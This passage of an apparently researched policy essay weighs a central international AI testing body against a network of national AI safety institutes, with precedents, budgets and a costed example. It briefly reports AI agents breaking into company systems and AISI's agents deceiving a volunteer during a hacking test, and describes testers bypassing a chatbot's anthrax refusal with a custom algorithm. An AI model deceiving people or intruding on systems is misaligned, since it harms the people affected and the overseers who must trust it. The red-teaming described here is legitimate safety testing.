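*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) says that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. That is a lot to achieve in a one-year presidency. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. The summer's events were evidently not enough of a crisis, because Trump refused even though he knew by September that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

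### Why a central body might be necessary

Supporters of a central body start from the fact that the risks cross borders. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that a possible British frontier AI law would need an international scope because models and their effects travel so easily. But it uses this premise to argue for a better British law, not for a world institution. Computer viruses also cross borders, and national teams deal with them by warning each other. Cross-border risk is therefore a reason for some kind of cooperation, but not for any particular form of it.

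Very few states host frontier developers. If most of these companies are in the United States and China, then those two governments decide what everyone else learns about the models. This arguably makes a global body less necessary, because two governments can reach a deal more easily than 193. Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI at their September meeting. A deal between them might reduce the danger considerably, but neither government would have any duty to share test results with countries such as Kenya or Norway.

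Middle-sized economies could also build their own AI models together. According to an August memo from Uppsala University (2026), they currently have to either depend on foreign models or limit their use of AI and risk falling behind economically and militarily. The memo's third option is to pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models. This would give them their own models to inspect, but it would be very expensive and would add another frontier developer whose models need testing.

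The claim that other states cannot obtain access has the best recent evidence. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Digital Watch reports that Anthropic had to remove both models for all customers to comply. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, thought it a "good thing" that American officials had recognised the danger, but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. A government that can withdraw a finished model from foreign customers can also keep an unfinished one from foreign testers, as the US government reportedly did to AISI in September.

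However, a new agency would not automatically have access. Britain got its access back after lobbying by its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). An agency in Geneva would have less influence in Washington than Britain does, unless the United States had agreed in advance to let the agency's inspectors in.

Finally, countries may not trust each other's testers. A buyer in Brazil may suspect CAISI of favouring American models, and a Chinese institute of favouring Chinese ones. International staff would help, because inspectors from several countries could watch each other as well as the model.

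Developers would also be reluctant to send their models to an agency with employees from dozens of governments. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said in October that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, and sharing a model with the agency could add to that risk. The agency could instead send its testers to the developer, so that the model never left the developer's premises. Nuclear inspection works roughly this way, and it would be the only version with much chance of American or Chinese consent.

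If a model is already public, a sceptic in Brazil can rerun the test. The argument for a single body is therefore much stronger for unreleased closed models, where outsiders cannot repeat the tests, than for testing in general.

### The original proposals

Two papers from 2023 laid out most of the options that governments are now discussing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) divided the possible functions among four bodies. The first would build expert consensus on risks, the second would set standards and perhaps monitor whether countries follow them, the third would spread access to advanced AI, and the fourth would bring leading researchers together to work on safety.

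Separating them was sensible, because their members have different reasons to join. A developing country may want access to AI but have little interest in paying for inspections. Other institutions have also taken on some of the functions since then. The UN panel provides expert assessment, and WAICO promises training and access. The second body still has no equivalent, and it is also the one that the United States most clearly rejects.

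*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a new international institution, the International AI Organization. It would certify countries, rather than test models or license companies, by checking whether each country oversees its own developers to an agreed standard. Member states would refuse to import products that rely on AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country specialised chips.

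This would need far fewer technical staff than a global laboratory, and companies' secrets would stay with their own governments. Its weakness is that members have to be willing to give something up. For example, a ban on products that contain American AI would currently cover much of the software European offices use.

### How the precedents differ

The nuclear comparison is the most popular but probably the least helpful for inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors weigh, seal and film the material and compare their findings with the state's accounts. They treat about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so they know how large a discrepancy matters. Model weights have no comparable threshold amount, and a thief can copy them in hours without removing the original, so a later count would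 not reveal the theft.

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, which are physical and expensive. They could then estimate how large a model a company could train, but not what the model could do, and developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

The political structure of the nuclear system also makes it a poor fit for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons have to accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, choose which of their facilities to open. An AI agency with the same rules would fully inspect countries such as Norway but let the United States and China decide whether to open their frontier developers to inspection. The subtitle of *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) is "Transferable lessons or false equivalence?",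 and for inspections the comparison is closer to a false equivalence.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a better match for scientific assessment. It reviews published research and does none of its own. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later but also slow to produce. A full round of reports takes five to seven years. The two AI panels already follow this model without the line-by-line approval, so scientific assessment does not require another institution. The comparison fails on access to evidence, because thousands of independent scientists can measure sea temperature, but only a developer can observe how its unreleased model behaves unless it gives others access.

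The International Civil Aviation Organization is the most useful of the three and one of the models for Trager and colleagues' proposal. It sets standards for flying, and since 1999 its auditors have checked whether each country has the laws, inspectors and licensing system to apply them. It does not inspect airlines or ground planes. Each country decides whether to restrict flights from states with poor oversight.

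International aviation safety oversight works partly because planes have to land. If European officials distrust an airline, they can refuse it permission to land, and the airline loses the route. An AI model on a server in California can reach a user in Nairobi without passing through a border check. Governments can still put pressure on the company's local offices, payments and business customers, but that takes more effort than barring an airline, and some users will get around the restrictions.

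Auditing AI oversight on the aviation model also requires a national or regional regulator to audit. The EU has the AI Office, while the United States has a voluntary review under an order that rules out turning it into a licence. Auditors could report that American oversight fell below the standard, which might be true and even useful, but the White House would be unlikely to join an organisation for that purpose.

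### Komaitis's case for a network

Komaitis thinks the call's demands for testing and independent evaluation are essential, but doubts that a new institution is needed. Governments currently depend on the companies they want to regulate for the evidence they need to do it. Komaitis would fix this by building expertise in many countries and connecting it, as engineers did with the internet.

Several organisations run the internet, each with a narrow job. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries hand out the numbers that identify devices, and ICANN coordinates domain names. Internet security developed in a similar way. In 1988, a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was chaotic. Engineers set up a coordination centre, but it never became a world authority. Response teams multiplied in companies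 and countries, and in 1990 they created a forum, FIRST, to exchange information.

Komaitis wants the AI institutes to grow along these lines. They would need common standards, secure ways to share sensitive findings, accreditation to show who can handle frontier systems, and "pathways to controlled model access".

The last item matters most. A response team in Finland could study the Morris worm without its author's permission, because the worm was on Finnish computers, or could have been. An institute in Finland cannot study a closed model before release unless the developer and, lately, the developer's government agree. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, but accreditation only shows that a tester deserves access and does not oblige anyone to grant it.

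The internet's standards also enforced themselves to some extent, because a network that ignored them could not exchange data with others. A developer that ignores a testing standard, however, can sell its model just as easily. The US government also had authority over part of the system for much of the internet's history, since ICANN managed the central directory of addresses under contract to it until 2016. That arrangement worked tolerably well because the government mostly chose not to interfere.

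So Komaitis's network survives the concentration of developers for some functions but not for others:

| Function | Institutes that share results | What one body would add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing public models | Works well, since anyone can buy or download them | Little |
| Testing unreleased closed models | Works only if the developer and its government agree | A right of access, if the home state has accepted one |
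| Reporting incidents | Works among institutes that trust each other | A contact point for countries with no institute |
| Scientific assessment | Institutes supply evidence to the existing panels | Little |
| Setting standards | Quick, but with few members | Wider acceptance, probably more slowly |
| Auditing national oversight | Awkward, since members would judge their partners | Auditors who do not answer to one government |
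| Convening states in an emergency | Possible through the UN or G20 | A standing duty to meet at an agreed threshold |

Convening may be the easiest of these to agree on, because states give up very little by promising to attend a meeting. France arranged the September session of the Security Council without any new institution. But a duty to meet when a model crosses a threshold only works if somebody can show that it has crossed it, and for an unreleased model that again requires access to the model.

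### When the home government says no

Suppose an American company plans to start selling a closed model worldwide on 1 March. In January, the White House tells it to keep foreign testers out until the launch, and the company complies.

In a network, the foreign institutes have nothing to share before the launch. CAISI might have tested the model and could send them a summary, but they would be unable to check it. Britain could complain, and the September dispute suggests that this sometimes works for a close ally, but a complaint from Kenya would probably fail. On 1 March, every institute can buy access and start testing at once, in as many languages as its staff speak. Within days they may find flaws that customers can exploit. They still will not know what the model can do without its safeguards, and anyone who wanted to misuse it will have had access for just as long as they have.

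With a central body, the result depends on whether the United States has joined. If it has, and has accepted inspections, the refusal breaks a treaty. Inspectors may still be unable to get in, because nobody can force open an American data centre, but the refusal would be public and formal, so other governments would know it was not an ordinary scheduling problem. After Trump's speech, the realistic case is that the United States has not joined, and the new agency waits until 1 March with everyone else.

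Countries that buy frontier models have some power of their own. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion a month outside the United States, and a group of countries refuses to allow its sale until their testers have had it for three months. The company would lose up to $150 million if the group accounts for 5% of foreign sales, and up to $1.8 billion if it accounts for 60%. Facing the larger loss, its executives would appeal to the White House.

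Holding such a group together would be difficult. Businesses in member countries would go three months without a model that their competitors elsewhere were using, so each government would be tempted to allow the model in early. Lost sales also might not influence the US government, since its June directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer. The threat of lost sales is weaker against a company that plans to keep its best model for itself or for selected American partners.

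Still, this is the only response that would not need American or Chinese consent, and it could begin without a world institution. The countries that signed the Finnish and Norwegian call could write the same condition of sale into their own laws and accept a test by any institute the group had accredited. The EU already has the legal power to demand access to models on its market, and AISI has the staff to test them. A small secretariat could keep the list of accredited testers and record which governments had granted exceptions. If the group grew large enough, the United States and China would gain a reason to join, because joining would let them help write the conditions their own companies had to meet.

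## Design choices that affect effectiveness

Even if a group of countries accredited testers for the models they buy, a good test would protect a hospital only if someone there learned the result and acted on it effectively.

An institute's effectiveness depends on four steps: it learns something new, the right people hear about it in time, they act, and their action lowers the risk. Better tests therefore do little to lower risk if nobody reads the results. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, only about 24% of the work ends in lower risk (0.7⁴).

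| Step | What to measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The institute learns something | Share of findings that the developer and other testers did not already have | Ten trivial flaws count for more than one serious one |
| The right people hear in time | Days until the result reaches the person who has to decide | That person may not understand it |
| They act | Decisions that changed, and the reasons given | Officials may cite a finding to justify an existing plan |
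| Risk falls | Whether a fix survives a retest months later, and how many serious incidents follow | Better reporting makes incidents appear to rise |

AISI's warning to the prime minister in November 2026 passed through the early steps very quickly. On 29 November, its directors wrote that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They added that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The transcript Byrne published shows Burnham reading parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day. The Prime Minister's Office announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham.

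It is harder to tell whether the letter caused any of this. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter arrived. He may mainly have used the letter for authoritative words in a speech he already planned to make. But he had also talked to AISI in the preceding days and said it prompted him to speak, so AISI's influence may go beyond the letter.

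Nobody can yet say whether the risk has fallen. Burnham told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The government plans to require essential services by law to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If the law works, reported attacks will probably rise even if Britain becomes safer.

Progress is easier to measure when the body that finds a problem can also fix it. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two government pilots used frontier AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in the government's own systems. The government did not have to persuade anyone else to act. However, some of the flaws may have been useless to an attacker.

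### What the institutes have to work with

AISI has the largest known budget of any institute. It has £240 million for the four years from April 2026, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million in October, without giving a period. The addition would raise AISI's budget from £60 million to £90 million a year if spread over the same four years, or to £120 million a year if spread over two.

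*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists CAISI's 2026 budget as $11.0 million, though members of Congress put it at $10 million in their *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The administration has requested $28.0 million for 2027, but Congress was still considering the request in June. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories by about 14%, so CAISI might grow while the laboratories around it lose scientists.

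The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen (reported in Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission counts lawyers, economists and administrative assistants among the Office's staff, so the total is not comparable with AISI's "over 100", which DSIT (2026) gives for technical staff only.

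Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units have 71 people combined, with about 40 more contract posts expected in 2027. Fortune (2026) reported an expansion of 38 people, which probably refers to the same posts.

Singapore and Kenya have smaller institutes. Singapore's has led several of the Network's joint tests, while Kenya's has mostly contributed tasks and language checks.

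| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office | Singapore | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £240m over four years from April 2026, plus £120m announced in October | $11.0m in 2026; $28.0m requested for 2027 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Staff | Over 100 technical (July 2026) | Unclear | Over 140 in total (2026) | Unclear | Permanent team, size unclear |
| Pay | Lower than private salaries | Unclear | New posts are on contracts; pay unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
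| Host | DSIT, which ministers merged with another department in July 2026 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission's digital directorate | A university | Unclear |
| Computing power | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No public record of its own |
| Publication | Mostly private until December 2025, more open since | Reports on Chinese models; reportedly told to stop publishing on frontier models | Unclear | Publishes joint tests and methods | Contributes to the Network's published tests |

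The gaps make it hard to judge whether any of these bodies gives good value. The most serious gap is computing power, which limits how thoroughly an institute can test. Pay matters nearly as much, since the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee names access to talent and developers' voluntary cooperation as the two things that have made AISI's work possible.

### What to test, and who should do it

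An institute with a broad remit can compare different dangers and is more likely to notice unexpected ones, but its experts have less time for each subject. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described an office with well over 100 responsibilities and a little more than 125 staff, though it had attracted some top researchers to its safety unit.

AISI's remit is also widening. In autumn 2026, ministers gave it a role in planning for incidents involving AI agents, asked it to propose international standards, and offered its expertise to developers and other countries. Each task is reasonable, but AISI's specialists have to fit them in alongside testing new models.

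Britain chose to create a separate public body for some of its work on biology, so AISI does not have to take this on. The Treasury's October package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. But OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, so it will initially rely on two companies whose models AISI tests.

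A specialised institute has to choose what to study before it knows where the dangers are. For example, AISI's agents deceived a volunteer during a hacking test. A team that only counted successful break-ins might have treated the deception as a security lapse and missed what it revealed about the agents' behaviour.

An institute can also pay others to do the testing. CAISI's chemistry test with Scale AI covered about 30 models, which CAISI would have struggled to fund alone on its small budget. Using contractors can also spare an institute from paying a permanent specialist's salary after a subject stops mattering.

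In-house testing makes more sense when the methods are dangerous or the institute will need them again. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to bypass its safeguards. AISI can improve that algorithm and reuse it on the next model without trusting a contractor with it. An institute that contracts out all its testing may have to keep buying the same expertise, and still needs staff who can judge the results.

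### How fast, and how openly

A developer about to launch a model wants results within days. Testers can save time and money by giving the model less computing power. However, AISI warned in July 2026 that cheaper tests may understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

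Repeating a test with a low token limit does not necessarily help. If a model needs 60 million tokens to break into a network but each run stops at 20 million, it will score zero however many times testers run it. A longer test would find the danger, but perhaps only after the model's release.

The best compromise is probably a quick test to inform the launch, followed by a longer one for network defenders. The institute should state the computing limit beside both results. The main drawback is that a developer may treat a reassuring result from the quick test as final.

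Safety checks also slow testing down, including the internet controls that AISI tightened after the July incident.

Openness has a different drawback. A published finding can reach security staff the institute has never met, but attackers can read it too. Whether to publish therefore depends on the information. AISI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy gives defenders a reason to hurry and offers attackers little practical help, whereas someone could use a working jailbreak the same day it was published.

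Classifying everything would keep the jailbreak secret, but it would also keep the warning from most of the people who need it. If CAISI was in fact ordered to stop publishing on frontier models, an American hospital may now learn more about American models from the British government than from its own.

### A science ministry or a security agency

Placing an institute in a science ministry makes it easier for the institute to publish and work with outside researchers, but does not guarantee stability. In July 2026, Burnham merged DSIT with the business and trade department and moved digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Four months later, AISI's web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), still described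 the institute as part of DSIT. A larger ministry with more responsibility for business may also put more pressure on AISI to please the companies it tests.

However, AISI has gained a more direct route to the prime minister. His AI Taskforce sits in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). In September, AISI's Jade Leung became both the taskforce's security adviser and the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). This should help urgent findings reach decision-makers, but Leung now advises on government policy while helping to lead a body whose findings might contradict it.

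CAISI is also part of a scientific agency, NIST, but none of the five focus areas NIST listed for it in March 2026 was about warning the public.

A security agency has secure buildings, cleared staff and knowledge of real attackers, so it would be a good host for tests that depend on secrets. But it would probably publish less, and it might share the NSA's conflict of interest.

Several departments may want a say in the institute's work, regardless of where it is housed. When Senator Budd wrote to the White House about CAISI in June, he copied the heads of the Treasury, the Commerce Department, Homeland Security and the NSA, as well as the White House chief of staff.

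A science ministry seems the better host for an institute that mainly warns the public and develops shared methods, provided security agencies lend it staff. In Britain's limited version of this arrangement, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but they still need to agree who would take charge in an emergency.

### Should AISI rely less on early access?

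Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI has built its work around early access, which the September dispute showed it can lose. AISI also faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should continue early testing but put more effort into the assurance industry and shared research.

Assurance firms check AI systems for the organisations that make or use them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the British industry provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. They cite an estimate from DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Growth on that scale would be extraordinary, so the estimate deserves caution.

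AISI would help set requirements for critical infrastructure. It would also develop Inspect into the industry's standard tool, which would lower costs for new firms. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly thinks Britain could export assurance.

One proposal for shared research covers ways to verify developers' claims, identify AI agents and trace what those agents did. AISI would help choose the questions and lend its technical teams to ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research. On this view, AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers.

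The main objection to AISI supporting the assurance industry is that other bodies can do much of this work, while very few can test unreleased models without safeguards and take the results straight to ministers. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the government already has a separate group working on assurance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri reply, in effect, that no public body is better placed than AISI to support the industry. A consortium may lack AISI's technical skill, but that skill comes partly from testing the newest models, and if AISI did less of this testing, both its skill and Inspect might get worse.

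Promoting the industry would also create a conflict of interest, because AISI might hesitate to criticise a British firm it had helped win contracts.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri are still right about the danger of dependence. In a year without early access, AISI should be able to do useful work by testing open models, testing closed ones after launch and improving its methods. Verification research most deserves extra effort, because it could reduce the need for access. A developer that refuses to share a model might agree to prove something narrower, such as which tests it ran. In October, the government promised more support for this research but left the details for later. AISI can leave most of the work of growing the assurance industry to others.

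### A country with €10 million and 40 posts

Suppose a middle-sized country with no frontier developer has €10 million a year, roughly CAISI's budget, and 40 posts. A specialist costs €140,000 a year including overheads, and other staff cost €90,000 each. All figures in this example are invented.

The government is considering three plans. A full laboratory would test models for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. A specialised team would study only how agents behave in the country's languages, and run that part of the Network's joint tests. An interpretation unit would read other institutes' results, check a few, and advise ministries and hospitals on what to do.

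| Plan | Posts | Staff cost | Secure systems | Computing and contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full laboratory | 40, including 30 specialists | €5.1m | €2.0m | €2.9m | €10.0m |
| Specialised team | 25, including 20 specialists | €3.25m | €1.0m | €2.25m | €6.5m |
| Interpretation unit | 15, including 8 specialists | €1.75m | €0.25m | €0.5m | €2.5m |

The laboratory would have only seven or eight specialists for each subject, while the specialised team would have 20 for one.

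Suppose the laboratory makes 12 new findings a year if developers give it early access, but only four if it has to wait for public models. Suppose the specialised team makes eight, because few others work on its subject. For both groups, assume that half of the findings reach the right people in time, that those people act on 40% of the findings they receive, and that 70% of the actions work. Then 14% of findings reduce risk (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7), which is about 1.7 a year for the laboratory with early access, 0.6 without it, and 1.1 for the specialised team.

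The interpretation unit makes no findings of its own. Other institutes produce 20 findings a year that matter to the country, and the unit raises the share that reaches the right people from 25% to 50%. This means five more findings reach them each year, and 1.4 of those reduce risk (5 × 0.4 × 0.7). The unit does better than the specialised team for less than half the money.

The country can also have both the specialised team and the interpretation unit. Together they would use all 40 posts but only €9 million, and produce about 2.5 successes a year. On these figures, this is clearly the best plan, even if the laboratory gets early access.

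A laboratory with early access would do better than the combined plan if other governments classified most of their results and left fewer than eight useful findings a year. It would also do better if ministries already heard about 45% of foreign findings without help, because the interpretation unit would then add very little. A country with its own frontier developer would have a stronger case for a laboratory because it could get access more easily. If one finding about a biological weapon mattered more than all the others, counting successes would give the wrong answer.

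The case for the laboratory would be weaker if the country struggled to hire specialists. If half the specialist posts were empty, the laboratory would have fewer than four people for each subject.

Getting people to act on more warnings might be more valuable than any change to testing. If they acted on 60% of the warnings they received instead of 40%, the combined plan would produce about 1.3 more successes a year, which is more than the whole specialised team contributes. The country could spend its remaining €1 million on engineers who help hospitals install fixes.

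It might also need a way for hospitals to report what goes wrong. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without such reports, the government would struggle to tell whether the engineers or the institute had made anyone safer.
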